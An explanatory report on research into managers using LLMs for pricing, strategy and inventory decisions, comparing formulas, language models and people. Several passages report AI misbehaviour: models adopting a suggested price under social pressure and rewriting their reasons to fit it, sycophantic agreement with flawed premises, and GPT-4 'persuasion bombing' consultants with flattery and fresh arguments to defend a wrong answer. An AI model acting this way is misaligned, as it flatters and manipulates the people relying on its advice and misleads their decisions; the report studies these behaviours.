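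AI can also shift a decision without making a specific recommendation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which managers worked on a problem about employees' behaviour and working conditions. Those who used ChatGPT were more likely to propose control-based solutions than employee-centred ones. A manager influenced in this way has no recommendation to reject and may never notice the influence.

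### Advice that echoes the user

Managers who ask an LLM for a second opinion often mention the first opinion they received. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, by Cohen and Hage-Youssef, tested how this affects the model's answer in a pricing experiment from July 2026. The researchers gave two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, a brief for a premium T-shirt that cost $12 to make, with competitors' price ranges and a target margin. Without a suggested price, the models recommended about $64 and $57 on average, respectively. The researchers then added a sentence in which someone, from an intern to the consulting firm McKinsey, suggested a particular price. They collected more than 350,000 recommendations across the experiment.

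A suggestion given before the model answered moved its answer partway toward the suggested price. A suggestion of $78 raised Haiku's average by about $6. A suggestion of $70 raised GPT-5.4 Mini's by about $11, and in 85% of those runs the model's answer was within $2 of the suggested price. The source also affected Haiku's answer. When the suggestion was $52, Haiku's answer fell by almost $8 if the figure was McKinsey's and by less than $3 if it was an intern's.

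Some of this is reasonable, since an experienced adviser's price may reflect information missing from the brief. The results are harder to defend when the suggestion came after the model had answered. In those cases, the researchers asked the model if it was sure, repeated the suggested price with its source, and pressed up to four more times if the model did not adopt it.

| Suggested price (Haiku / GPT) | Haiku adopts it at once | Haiku adopts it in the end | GPT adopts it at once | GPT adopts it in the end |
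|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, below cost | 0% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| $30 / $26 | 84% | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| $52 / $47 | 100% | 100% | 26% | 69% |
| $78 / $70 | 98% | 100% | 32% | 68% |
| $100 / $90 | 64% | 99% | 1% | 11% |
| $160, far above the category | 13% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Haiku also rewrote its reasons to fit its new answer. In one exchange, it first recommended $48 as a competitive launch price for a shirt. When told that an intern thought $160 was right, it moved to exactly $160, reclassified the shirt as a luxury product and described $48 as a strategic risk. A manager who read only the final answer would see a confident argument for $160 and might take it as independent support for the intern's idea.

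The experiment covers one product, and the two models behaved so differently under pressure that the figures can't be generalized to all LLMs. A third model, Gemini 3 Flash, showed little systematic response to the suggestions, but its answers were too erratic for the researchers to use. Making the brief vaguer left the effects of an initial suggestion largely unchanged, so a more detailed brief probably wouldn't reduce them. It would be simpler to ask for the model's price before mentioning any other, then present a rival price in a new conversation as one of several options, without saying where it came from.

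A wrong premise in the question can cause the same trouble as a wrong price. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave four larger models 30 business scenarios, ranging from daily operations to strategy. When a manager's instructions rested on a flawed assumption, some models challenged it, while others showed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. A firm can test for this before buying a model by giving each candidate a few instructions that the firm's staff know to be mistaken.

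### Doubts that the model argues away

An AI model does not always change its answer when a person questions it, and keeping a wrong answer can be as harmful as dropping a right one. The best-known evidence comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) consultants with GPT-4 as it was in June 2023. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. The researchers gave 373 of the consultants a different problem, a business case with figures and interview notes, chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

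On this case, 84% of consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had an introduction to writing prompts. But the average coherence rating of their written work rose from 5.86 without AI to 6.90 with GPT-4 and 7.33 when they also had the introduction, so a partner who skimmed the results for quality would have preferred the less accurate group. BCG's research arm, the Henderson Institute, adds that even participants who were warned about wrong answers did not challenge the output.

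Some consultants did try to check GPT-4's work. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes how Randazzo and co-authors studied 72 BCG employees who had to recommend one of a fictional company's clothing brands for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and identified a pattern they call "persuasion bombing". When a consultant asked for a justification, GPT-4 typically replied with more statistics in favour of its original choice. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised transparency, but kept its conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of calculations, appeals to its own credibility and expressions of partnership.

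Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the case may not have a correct answer. The model's age is a real limitation. The second objection is weaker if the case is the one from the larger experiment, as it appears to be, because 84% of the consultants who worked without AI gave the answer that the graders counted as correct.

GPT-4 tended to keep its answers when challenged, while Haiku readily changed them, and the two results look hard to reconcile. Cohen and Hage-Youssef note that earlier research is also mixed, with models sticking to their first answer in some studies and giving too much weight to a contradiction in others. The wording of the challenge may explain part of the difference. The pricing researchers proposed a different answer and named its source, whereas many of the consultants asked for clarification or a justification.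 If so, a model's reply depends heavily on how the person phrases the challenge, and is weak evidence of whether the first answer was right.

Better evidence has to come from outside the conversation. The researchers advise checking facts elsewhere, for instance by recalculating a growth rate in a spreadsheet. They also suggest a second LLM used only to criticise the first one's output. As the gift-card case showed, this second LLM needs access to the underlying records.

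### Three working styles

The BCG consultants all had GPT-4 and the final say, but they used both very differently. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) sorted 244 consultants by how they worked with GPT-4 when recommending a brand in a memo to the chief executive.

| | Cyborgs | Centaurs | Self-automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of consultants** | 60% | 14% | 27% |
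| **Way of working** | Went back and forth with the AI at every stage | Ran the analysis and asked the AI for specific help | Handed over the whole task |
| **Accuracy of the recommendation** | Lower than centaurs | Highest | Lower than centaurs |
| **Persuasiveness of the memo** | High | High | Lower |
| **Skill** | Learned to work with AI | Deepened their business knowledge | Gained neither |

*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one "centaur" who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. "Self-automators" typically pasted all the data into one prompt, and 44% of them submitted the output unchanged. "Cyborgs" broke the task into parts, pointed out contradictions and asked the AI to check itself, but its confident replies still persuaded some of them to accept the wrong answer.

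Candelon and colleagues write that cyborgs maintained their business skills, while Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, reports that they gained little. Both accounts can be true if the cyborgs' skills stayed about the same. The evidence on skill seems to come from recorded conversations and follow-up interviews, which can show that a consultant asked for a formula but not whether the consultant could still use it a month later.

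The accuracy finding is also limited because the consultants chose their own style. Those who were already confident analysts may have become centaurs, and they might have done best with any method. Only about 34 consultants were centaurs. A firm could test whether the style itself helps by having half of a team complete their own analysis before they use the AI.

Candelon and colleagues point out that a cyborg who argues for an hour and then accepts a revised answer can look identical in the firm's records to a self-automator who accepts the first one. The share of proposals that managers approve unchanged is therefore a poor measure of how carefully they review them.

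### When people add something

People are most clearly useful when they know something the AI does not, like the swimsuit manager who has heard about the roadworks. Sharing that knowledge before the AI answers may do more good than using it afterwards, because the manager then doesn't have to catch a bad order. Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested scenarios in which the models first pointed out what was unclear in a request and human experts then filled the gaps. This improved the advice on strategic, tactical and operational questions, most of all in how well it kept to the stated constraints. The advice was rated by an automated grader that the team had validated against human judgment, so the gain in actual results is unknown.

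People also need to be able to see an error to correct it. In the innovation experiment, screeners who clicked around an entry more were more likely to override GPT-4 when it had rejected the entry on factual grounds, particularly if it had given reasons. A person can check a factual reason against the application. But the screeners who clicked more may equally have already disagreed with GPT-4 and wanted support, and their overrides were not necessarily correct.

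The display can make checking easier. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), some people saw an AI's recommendation, some saw only an explanation, and others could compare the evidence for several possible answers. Leaving out the recommendation reduced overreliance. But people who saw only an explanation often failed to use good advice, and their underreliance score was 41, compared with 18 for those who saw a recommendation. The score was 24 for people who could compare the evidence, so that display looks like the better compromise.

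Reviewers can learn when to trust an AI only if they find out how their decisions turned out. A shop manager who orders stock every week soon finds out. Participants in the inventory experiment by Baek and colleagues did a simplified version of this task. Someone who screens new ventures may wait years, and never learns what the rejected ones would have achieved. *Innovating with Generative AI* proposes training screening models on results after launch instead of on past screening decisions, but ideas that the firm turned down have no such results.

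General training does not replace such feedback, at least on the evidence from BCG, where the consultants who received an introduction to prompting did worst on the hard case. Kellogg, one of the researchers who studied the working styles, recommends letting new employees experiment with AI and giving them feedback on their output, so that they learn where AI works and where it doesn't. This advice is plausible, but these experiments did not test it.

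Checking also takes time, and using AI tends to make people spend less of it. On the hard case, consultants took about 38 minutes on average without AI, 31 with GPT-4, and 26 with GPT-4 and the introduction. The fastest group was also wrong most often. A firm that wants its managers to check an AI's proposals probably has to set aside time for it and specify which figures to check, because managers won't automatically use the time AI saves for checking.

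### What stronger models change

All the models in these experiments have stronger successors. The BCG and innovation-screening studies used GPT-4, which scored 39% on a test of doctoral-level science questions where human experts score about 65%. By 2026 the leading model scored roughly 94%, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026). The pricing study used newer but small models. Ozturk Birim and colleagues used GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which are also no longer the best available. Even the newer meta-analysis depends on peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, and GPT-6 Astra, the model used to read those papers, is far more capable than GPT-4.

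The error rates therefore don't carry over to current models. A current model might well solve the BCG case, which would change the ranking of the working styles. Self-automators would be right as often as the model, and a centaur who trusted a spreadsheet over the AI might be wrong more often. Candelon and colleagues' advice to work like a centaur on important decisions is sound when the AI is likely to be wrong in ways the person can detect. A firm should check that this still holds for its own tasks every time it changes models.

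The findings about people are likely to hold for longer. People who follow a model's fluent reasons on matters of opinion will probably do the same with a better model, and its reasons will be more fluent. As AI overtakes people on more tasks, more decisions will resemble the hotel reviews, where people's changes made the AI's answers worse on average.

The reviewer's attention may also slip. The HBS AI Institute describes Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters on the effects of better AI assistance, and concludes that the joint performance of people and AI may not rise in step with the AI's accuracy. Bastani and Cachon argue in the Wharton School's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* that rarer errors make it harder and more expensive to motivate people to look for them.

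The model that does a task best is not necessarily the one that gives the best help with it. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared how well LLMs did work tasks alone with how well they assisted a worker. On five of seven tasks, the model that did the work best was not the best assistant. On three tasks, the unaided worker ranked above every assisted one, and only one model's guidance was better on average than no guidance. A firm that wants to keep a person in charge should therefore choose its model by testing it with the people who will use it, and the test should include a group that works without AI.

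## How do a formula, a language model and a person do on the same inventory decision?

Baek and colleagues compared how well a formula, an LLM and people decided how much of one product to order each week. The formula and the LLM earned more together than either did alone, and people who saw advice from both earned even more. But the best way to combine the formula and the LLM depended on whether deliveries could go missing. Another team has since built a better formula that beats every LLM method in the original test.

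### From a forecast to an order

Suppose the swimsuit shop earns €4 on each suit it sells and pays €1 a week to hold an unsold one. If it already has $q$ suits in stock, one more suit earns €4 if demand turns out higher than $q$, and costs €1 if it doesn't. The shop should keep adding suits until the expected gain from the next one no longer exceeds the expected cost. With $p$ for the margin, $h$ for the holding cost and $D$ for the week's demand, it reaches that point when

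$$p \cdot P(D > q) = h \cdot P(D \le q), \quad \text{so} \quad P(D \le q) = \frac{p}{p+h}.$$

Operations researchers call $p/(p+h)$ the critical fractile. Here it is 4/(4+1) = 0.8, so the shop should hold enough stock to meet all demand in 80% of weeks and accept selling out in the other 20%. If weekly demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the level that covers 80% of weeks lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean:

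$$100 + 0.84 \times 20 \approx 117.$$

A margin of €1 would lower the fractile to 0.5 and the order to 100, and a margin of €19 would raise the fractile to 0.95 and the order to 133.

Suppose a magazine features the suit and mean demand rises to 150 while the spread stays the same. The right order becomes 167, and a shop that kept stocking 117 would sell out in about 95% of weeks. The formula cannot correct for this by itself, because the mean is one of its inputs. This shift changes the right order by 50 suits, while raising the margin from €4 to €19 changes it by only 16, so an exact formula is of little use with an outdated forecast.

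If suits take four weeks to arrive, today's order has to allow for the suits already on their way. A base-stock rule sets a target for stock on hand and in transit combined, then orders the difference. Here the target has to cover five weeks of demand. Expected demand over that period is 500 suits, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of weeks to about 45, and the target comes to about 538.

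Baek and colleagues used a capped version, in which no order may exceed an average week's demand plus a safety margin. In this example the cap is 133 suits. If the shop has 380 suits on hand or on the way, it is 158 short of its target but orders only 133. The cap keeps a few busy weeks from triggering a large order that arrives a month later, when demand may have fallen again.

Their rule estimates demand from all past sales, weighting every week equally, and assumes that orders arrive when the supplier promised. Both choices cause errors when conditions change. If demand doubles from 100 to 200 after 20 weeks of records, the average is still only 133 ten weeks later. An order that never arrives still counts as stock in transit, so the rule keeps ordering too little.

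### Which should set the order?

The team tested the rule on InventoryBench, a collection of 1,320 ordering problems that it built and published. In 720 of them, demand follows an artificial pattern such as a sudden jump or a slow decline. The other 600 use the weekly sales of 200 products from the fashion chain H&M in 2019. These problems include dates and a product description, which the LLM can read but the formula cannot use. In a third of all the problems, deliveries arrive immediately, and in another third they take four weeks. In the rest, an order is equally likely to take one, two or three weeks or never arrive.

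The four methods were the formula alone, the LLM alone, and the two combinations described earlier. In the third, the LLM forecast demand and the formula set the order quantity. In the fourth, the LLM set the order quantity after receiving the formula's recommendation and an explanation of its assumptions. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the three models tested, on the same profit scale as before, where a perfect score is 1.

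| Method | Immediate delivery | Four-week delivery | Orders can go missing | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.445 |
| LLM alone | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.494 |
| LLM forecasts, formula orders | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.501 |
| Formula advises, LLM orders | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.538 |

The three columns by delivery time pool figures that *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recomputed from the released results. The original paper's text gives 0.218 instead of 0.24 for the third method with missing orders, but 0.218 does not fit the overall score that paper reports.

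The fourth method has the best overall score, 21% above the formula alone, but its lead over the third comes entirely from the problems with missing orders. When every order arrives, having the LLM forecast and the formula order works better. With immediate delivery, the formula is close to perfect once it has the right forecast, so the LLM has little to gain by changing the formula's order. With a four-week delay, whoever orders has to keep track of several weeks of stock in transit, which the LLM did badly on its own. Its forecasts also helped little there, at least for the H&M products, where the formula scored 0.302 alone and 0.303 with the LLM's forecasts, while an LLM that set the order with the formula's advice scored 0.307.

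Missing orders reverse the ranking because the formula keeps counting them as in transit. In one H&M problem, for a strap top, the formula counted 936 units in transit and recommended ordering nothing. In its written reasoning, the LLM treated several long-overdue shipments as lost. It put the real figure at 390 and ordered 210 units. When the LLM only supplies forecasts, the formula still subtracts the 936 units.

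A firm should therefore read the overall scores with its own suppliers in mind. On these figures, letting the LLM set the order works better on average when more than about one product in ten has deliveries this unreliable. Few shops have suppliers that lose a quarter of their orders, so the third method may suit more shops than the overall ranking suggests.

### Real shifts and imagined ones

On the artificial demand patterns, the LLM did best when demand changed in a clear direction. When demand rose steadily, the formula scored 0.626 alone and 0.791 with the LLM's forecasts, excluding problems with missing orders. In one problem, weekly demand doubled from about 100, and sales in the next two weeks were 273 and 170. The LLM then forecast a mean of about 220, slightly above the true 200. The formula's running average would have been around 111.

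When demand was stable, the formula alone did best, at 0.802 compared with 0.653 for the LLM alone. The LLM tended to infer shifts in demand that hadn't happened. In one problem, where demand had a constant mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25, sales reached 145 one week. Chance alone produces a week that high about twice in a 50-week run, but the LLM concluded that demand had shifted to a higher level and forecast 145 to 150 for the next week. Over the following five weeks, sales were 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63, and the LLM revised its account of the trend several times.

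The formula alone also did better when demand became more or less variable, moved in regular cycles or shifted more than once. This limits the case for LLM forecasts, because a shop doesn't know in advance which pattern it faces. The H&M products are closer to what a shop would face in practice. On those with reliable deliveries, the formula scored 0.486 alone and 0.537 with the LLM's forecasts, partly because an LLM can connect a swimwear description with the date.

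The ranking of the two combinations held for one of the other two models, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored 0.514 when it set the order and 0.493 when it only forecast. With the other, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, all three LLM methods scored about 0.46. Baek and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Mini made little use of the formula's recommendation. It scored only about 0.18 where orders could go missing, hardly better than the formula, so the reversal depends on using a model that detects the losses.

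### The LLM's weak response to costs

The LLM alone hardly responded when running out of stock became more costly. The two combinations fell between the LLM alone and the formula. The table shows the share of weeks that ended with stock left over, which should rise with the critical fractile.

| Method | Fractile 0.5 | Fractile 0.95 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.470 | 0.597 | 0.127 |
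| LLM forecasts, formula orders | 0.586 | 0.691 | 0.105 |
| Formula advises, LLM orders | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.069 |
| LLM alone | 0.736 | 0.764 | 0.028 |

Even the formula falls well short of the 0.95 target, because late and missing deliveries prevent any method from hitting it exactly. Comparing the methods is still informative. The more control the LLM had over the order, the less the order responded to costs.

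At every cost level, the LLM working alone had stock left over more often than any other method. This did serious harm only when running out was inexpensive. On the artificial patterns with a four-week delay, the LLM and the formula both scored about 0.78 on average when the margin was 19 times the holding cost. When the margin equaled the holding cost, the formula averaged 0.27 and the LLM 0.05. The true gap is probably wider, because the benchmark records any loss as a score of zero. A shop that sells high-margin goods could therefore leave ordering to an LLM for a long time without noticing the problem, then lose money as soon as it used the same system for a low-margin line.

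Earlier models had a similar weakness on a simpler version of the task, in which the seller orders once and any unsold stock becomes worthless. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), GPT-4 ordered about 182 units of a high-margin product and about 175 of a low-margin one, when it should have ordered 225 and 75. People in the comparison data also adjusted too little for margin, but they adjusted more than GPT-4, ordering about 177 and 134. An LLM that places orders may therefore be worse than a person at adjusting order size to margin, which is the part of the job the formula does best.

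### A better formula

The benchmark's formula is simple. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that analysts could add statistical methods for detecting shifts and trends, but argue that each needs careful tuning and that no standard procedure handles all ten artificial patterns. Liu and colleagues at the Chinese retailer JD.com built a more elaborate system. It scored 0.631 overall, against 0.538 for the best LLM method, and had the highest score in each delivery setting. Where orders could go missing, it scored 0.49, against 0.38 for Gemini 3 Flash with the formula's advice.

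Their system runs several simple forecasting methods and gives more weight to those that have recently predicted well, so it adapts to a jump in demand much faster than an average of all past weeks. It also simulates how stock will run down before a new order arrives, whereas the textbook rule subtracts all demand during the wait, even from customers who found the rack empty and so used up no stock. When deliveries are unreliable, the system estimates how often orders arrive, tests ordering rules in simulation, and limits the size of the catch-up order after one is lost.

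This system used an LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, only before it went into operation. The LLM used each H&M product's description to estimate its seasonal sales curve, and it proposed changes to the ordering rule. The final version includes one of its 52 proposals. Without the LLM's two contributions, the system still scored 0.618, so most of its lead comes from better operations research. The team called the LLM 674 times in all, while asking it for an order every week would have taken 64,200 calls.

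This weakens the conclusion that an LLM should set the order when deliveries can go missing. The LLM did better than a formula that ignored losses but worse than one that accounts for them. The LLM still has the advantage that it can respond to a problem nobody has programmed for. JD.com's team knew from the benchmark's description that orders could disappear, whereas a shop often doesn't know what will go wrong next year.

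The comparison somewhat favors the new system. Liu and colleagues chose part of their formula after seeing how it did on the test problems, and gave the LLM that proposed new rules a summary of the weak spots. Their program could also work out one week later whether an order had been lost, while the original formula counted lost orders as still in transit. That last advantage can't explain the system's lead of 0.57 to 0.44 on problems where every order arrives after four weeks.

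Liu and colleagues also let DeepSeek-V4-Flash adjust the finished system's orders each week, within limits, on 124 of the problems. The adjustments improved results by 0.010 for H&M products with unreliable deliveries and worsened them by 0.030 for those with a four-week delay. The other changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The direction of the effects fits the original results, but the LLM has much less to correct when the formula is good.

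### Adding a person

In the second part of their study, Baek and colleagues had 69 people in a classroom play an ordering game with three of the H&M products. Swimwear orders arrived immediately and blazer orders after one week. Trouser orders also took a week, but a quarter of them never arrived. Each participant played under three arrangements, one per product, in random order. In one, they saw the formula's recommendation and placed the order. In another, they also saw the LLM's recommendation and its reasons. In the third, the LLM placed the orders and the participant could send it written guidance every four weeks. Not everyone finished, which left 187 games to analyse.

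| Arrangement | Final authority | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | Formula | 0.376 |
| Formula advises a person | Person | 0.466 |
| Formula advises the LLM | LLM | 0.482 |
| Same, with a person's guidance every four weeks | LLM | 0.464 |
| Formula and LLM both advise a person | Person | 0.534 |

The LLM's advice helped people who already had the formula, adding 0.068 after adjustment for differences between players and products. Giving a person the final say also helped, as all three together beat the formula and LLM without a person by about 0.05. Neither result is likely to be due to chance, and the team registered its hypotheses before the experiment. The results are an encouraging exception to the average shortfall that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

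Guidance every four weeks had no such benefit. The LLM scored slightly lower with it than without it, although the difference could be due to chance. Many of the participants' messages were sensible, such as "some orders may never arrive, make more generous orders". But the LLM had to turn such advice into numbers, and a participant who saw a bad order had to wait for the next pause to say so. Baek and colleagues caution that better models or more frequent guidance could change this result. For now, the result suggests that a manager who wants to influence weekly orders should see each one before it goes out.

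### How many people gained?

The average can rise even if nobody gains from working with the AI in this stricter sense, as in the earlier example of the two managers. Ideally, each person would play the same product with and without the LLM to rule this out, but that isn't possible because anyone playing a second time would already know the demand.

Baek and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing groups. Suppose the AI alone earns 60. For each person who played without the LLM, take the higher of their own score and 60, and suppose that 70% of these figures are 65 or lower. Suppose also that 70% of the people who played with the LLM scored above 65. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so both percentages describe the same population. Any two subsets that each contain 70% of a population must share at least 40% of it, so at least 40% of people would score higher with the LLM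 than either they or the AI would alone.

The general formula looks for the threshold $t$ that gives the largest such overlap:

$$P(CE_i > 0) \ge \max_t \left[ F_a(t) - F_b(t) \right].$$

Here $CE_i$ is the complementarity effect for person $i$. $F_a(t)$ is the share of people for whom the better of their own score and the AI's is at most $t$, and $F_b(t)$ is the share who score at most $t$ with the AI's help.

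| Product | Average individual effect (95% interval) | Minimum share who gained (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | +0.048 (0.004 to 0.091) | 60.5% (36.0% to 80.5%) |
| Blazer | −0.012 (−0.037 to 0.009) | 30.2% (12.0% to 58.0%) |
| Trousers | +0.022 (−0.034 to 0.074) | 35.9% (15.6% to 66.0%) |

The main result is that at least 30% to 60% of people gained, depending on the product. But only the swimwear shows a clear average gain. For the blazer, the average estimate is slightly negative, even though at least 30% of people reportedly benefited. Both can be true if other participants did worse than the AI would have done without them. This matters to a firm with one buyer, because it can't count on having hired someone who gains.

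The minimum shares are probably also somewhat too high. Each estimate compares two groups of about 20 people at whichever threshold makes them differ most. With groups that small, the largest difference will usually be above zero by chance alone. For the same reason, the fact that the intervals exclude zero is weaker evidence than usual. The evidence that people added something on average is stronger than the evidence about how many of them did.

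### What people corrected

Participants changed the LLM's orders for much the same reasons that the LLM changed the formula's. They often departed from its recommendation just after a jump in demand. In summer they ordered fewer blazers than the LLM recommended, and as autumn approached they ordered more. With the trousers, the LLM sometimes failed to detect that orders had disappeared and followed the formula's low recommendation, and participants ordered well above it in the later weeks.

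Baek and colleagues describe people and LLMs as "co-pilots" that reason in similar ways but make partly different mistakes. The participants had no outside information like the roadworks notice. They saw essentially the same sales figures, stock levels and product descriptions as the LLM, so they contributed a second opinion on the same evidence. This makes the result more surprising, and possibly less durable. A second LLM might make some of the same corrections, and a formula that wrote off overdue orders would have made many of the corrections in the trousers game unnecessary, though the study tested neither. A manager with outside information could add something that neither a second LLM nor a better formula would replace.

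The pattern of changes shows where participants disagreed with the LLM on average, not whether each change was good. Their orders scored better overall, but some individual overrides must have cost money, as the blazer results suggest.

### What the classroom experiment leaves open

Every arrangement included the formula, and even the people Baek and colleagues count as "human alone" saw its recommendation. The experiment therefore supports adding a person to a system that already uses the formula, but it doesn't show that a person can replace the formula.

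A person might add more or less to an LLM without the formula than to one with it. The LLM without it makes more mistakes, especially with long delays and low margins, so a person would have more to correct. But these are calculation mistakes, which people are also poor at spotting. In the game, participants could compare two recommendations, and a large difference signaled that something needed attention. A manager who sees only an LLM's order of 210 has nothing to compare it with.

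The participants were volunteers with nothing at stake, and they managed one product at a time. A real buyer may handle hundreds and give each a few seconds. The classroom setting may matter less than it seems. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which students and experienced managers did about equally well in the Beer Game, a classic simulation of ordering along a supply chain. The choice of products is a bigger limitation. There were only three, the average effect varied among them, and one had a supply problem that the formula could not detect. With three other products, the person's contribution might have been larger or close to zero.

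### Stronger models

All three LLMs in the benchmark study were small, fast models, and each has more capable successors. InventoryBench's *Leaderboard* is open to new methods, but the ten public results that Liu and colleagues listed in September 2026 all come from the original formula and those three models. These results don't show how a leading model of late 2026 would do on the same problems, with or without a person.

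*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested newer models on a related task. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 ordered stock for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks. They had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, from noisy weekly reports and record their diagnoses. They identified 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week, but two of the four still had higher costs than a plain base-stock rule that did not use the warning signs.

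Some of the losses came from ordering too little after a correct diagnosis, and others from paying more for protection, such as air freight, than it was worth. Deb and Krishnan chose difficult scenarios, so the costs don't represent an ordinary half-year. But the gap between diagnosis and action suggests that better models may still do best when they supply the diagnosis and a formula determines the response. They did not test that combination.

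LLM agents did better than people in one simulation and worse in another. In the Beer Game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and small changes in customer demand can grow into large swings in orders further up the chain. Long and colleagues replaced the players with LLM agents, and their best setup cut costs by up to 80% relative to student teams. That setup included shared data and limits on what the agents could order, so the figure doesn't describe an unaided LLM. Results also varied considerably between repeats of the same game. Spending limits reduced the extreme orders, much as the cap in the base-stock rule does, and further training on the game's costs reduced them more. In *MerchantBench*, where LLM agents ran a simulated online shop for a year, the best agent ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets.

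The clearest progress is in using an LLM to write the formula. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave models a mathematical description of a type of ordering problem and asked for a program to solve any case of it. With one request per problem type, GPT-5.6 Sol produced programs that matched or beat the best method in the source paper on 32 of 34 inventory problems. Models released a few months earlier did much worse. The programs mostly adapted and tuned known rules, and a specialist can read and check them before use.

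This would give a small shop much better formulas than the one in the original benchmark. But Baek supplied every parameter, including the demand distribution. If a magazine feature raises mean demand from 100 to 150, a person or an LLM still has to notice the change and update the input.

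## Does an AI built on strategy theory help managers plan better?

A shop can have an LLM use a formula to set its weekly orders, but there is no such formula for strategy, so researchers have tried building LLM systems on a theory of how managers should reason about it. In a trial with 976 managers, one such system did not improve plans on average, while an ordinary chatbot running on the same model did.

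### Prediction and causal theory

The case for an AI built on strategy theory starts from a criticism of LLMs. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that strategy requires reasoning from a causal theory, which is different from predicting from data. An LLM learns which words tend to follow which, so in their view it can only restate what people have already written. A causal theory lets people reason about what an intervention would do, even one that nobody has tried.

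Suppose a swimsuit shop's records show that almost nobody buys a suit in January. Anyone predicting from those records would clear the racks in autumn. But the owner suspects that people who fly south in winter would buy suits if any shop in town still had them out. January sales would be low whether customers don't want suits or can't find any, so the owner can't tell from the records which is true and has to keep a rack out one January to find out.

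Felin and Holweg call this a "data-belief asymmetry", meaning a belief that the available evidence doesn't yet support, or even contradicts. They argue that new knowledge often begins with such a belief, because it leads someone to produce the missing evidence. The usual advice, by contrast, is to hold beliefs only as strongly as the evidence allows.

Felin and Holweg's main example is the Wright brothers. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds, so people would never fly. Many attempts at flight had failed, some fatally. The Wrights studied why, divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to get their own data on lift. Felin and Holweg also imagine an LLM in 1633, trained on everything written up to then. Most of those texts put the earth at the centre of the universe, so the model's answers would have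 contradicted Galileo.

These examples are weaker as a comparison of people with machines, because LeConte and the astronomers who disagreed with Galileo were people too. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they picked the flight example because the belief turned out to be correct, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or just early. A firm that backed every hunch its data contradicted would soon fail.

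Felin and Holweg's commercial argument seems stronger to me, because it doesn't depend on how well LLMs reason. If every competitor asks the same model, they will all get similar plans, and none will gain an advantage. Felin and Holweg therefore want firms to adapt AI to their own theories, data and documents. They also accept that AI could serve as a sparring partner on rare, important decisions.

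### The replies

Felin and Holweg were partly answering *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024), which found that LLMs could match entrepreneurs and investors in assessing new ventures. Both sides could be right, because a model that matches a typical investor may still miss the one odd idea that makes a fortune. But most firms' plans are not so unusual, so matching a typical professional would already be useful.

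*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction by Csaszar, Lee and colleagues to a 2026 journal issue on the subject, still lists causal reasoning among AI's significant limitations but stresses how fast AI is changing. In the abstract, they predict that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. On that view, a firm would delegate pricing tests to AI long before it delegated decisions about mergers.

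Felin and Holweg were describing the models of early 2024, and left open whether later ones might reason as people do. They cited tests in which LLMs failed familiar puzzles after a small change of wording. Those results no longer describe the leading models, which can work through problems they have not seen before, as the ordering programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate. The point about missing evidence still holds, because no model can look up January sales that no shop has made, though it could suggest putting out the rack.

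### How Aristotle works

The theory-based view of strategy turns Felin and Holweg's argument into a method. According to *Theory-Based Decisions*, decision makers "should be like scientists". They form a theory of how their firm could create value, work out what would have to be true, and run experiments to find out. The method gives each firm a structure for developing its own theory.

Camuffo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, built this structure into an AI system called Aristotle. They accept that LLMs lack a strategy framework and can't do genuine causal inference. They conclude that the designer should supply the framework. The full system has ten assistants, each with its own instructions, and a program called the orchestrator that decides which one should respond.

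One assistant checks whether the user's problem fits the method, and another helps the user restate it. The swimsuit shop's owner might start out wanting "more winter sales" and end up asking why winter travellers don't buy swimsuits in town.

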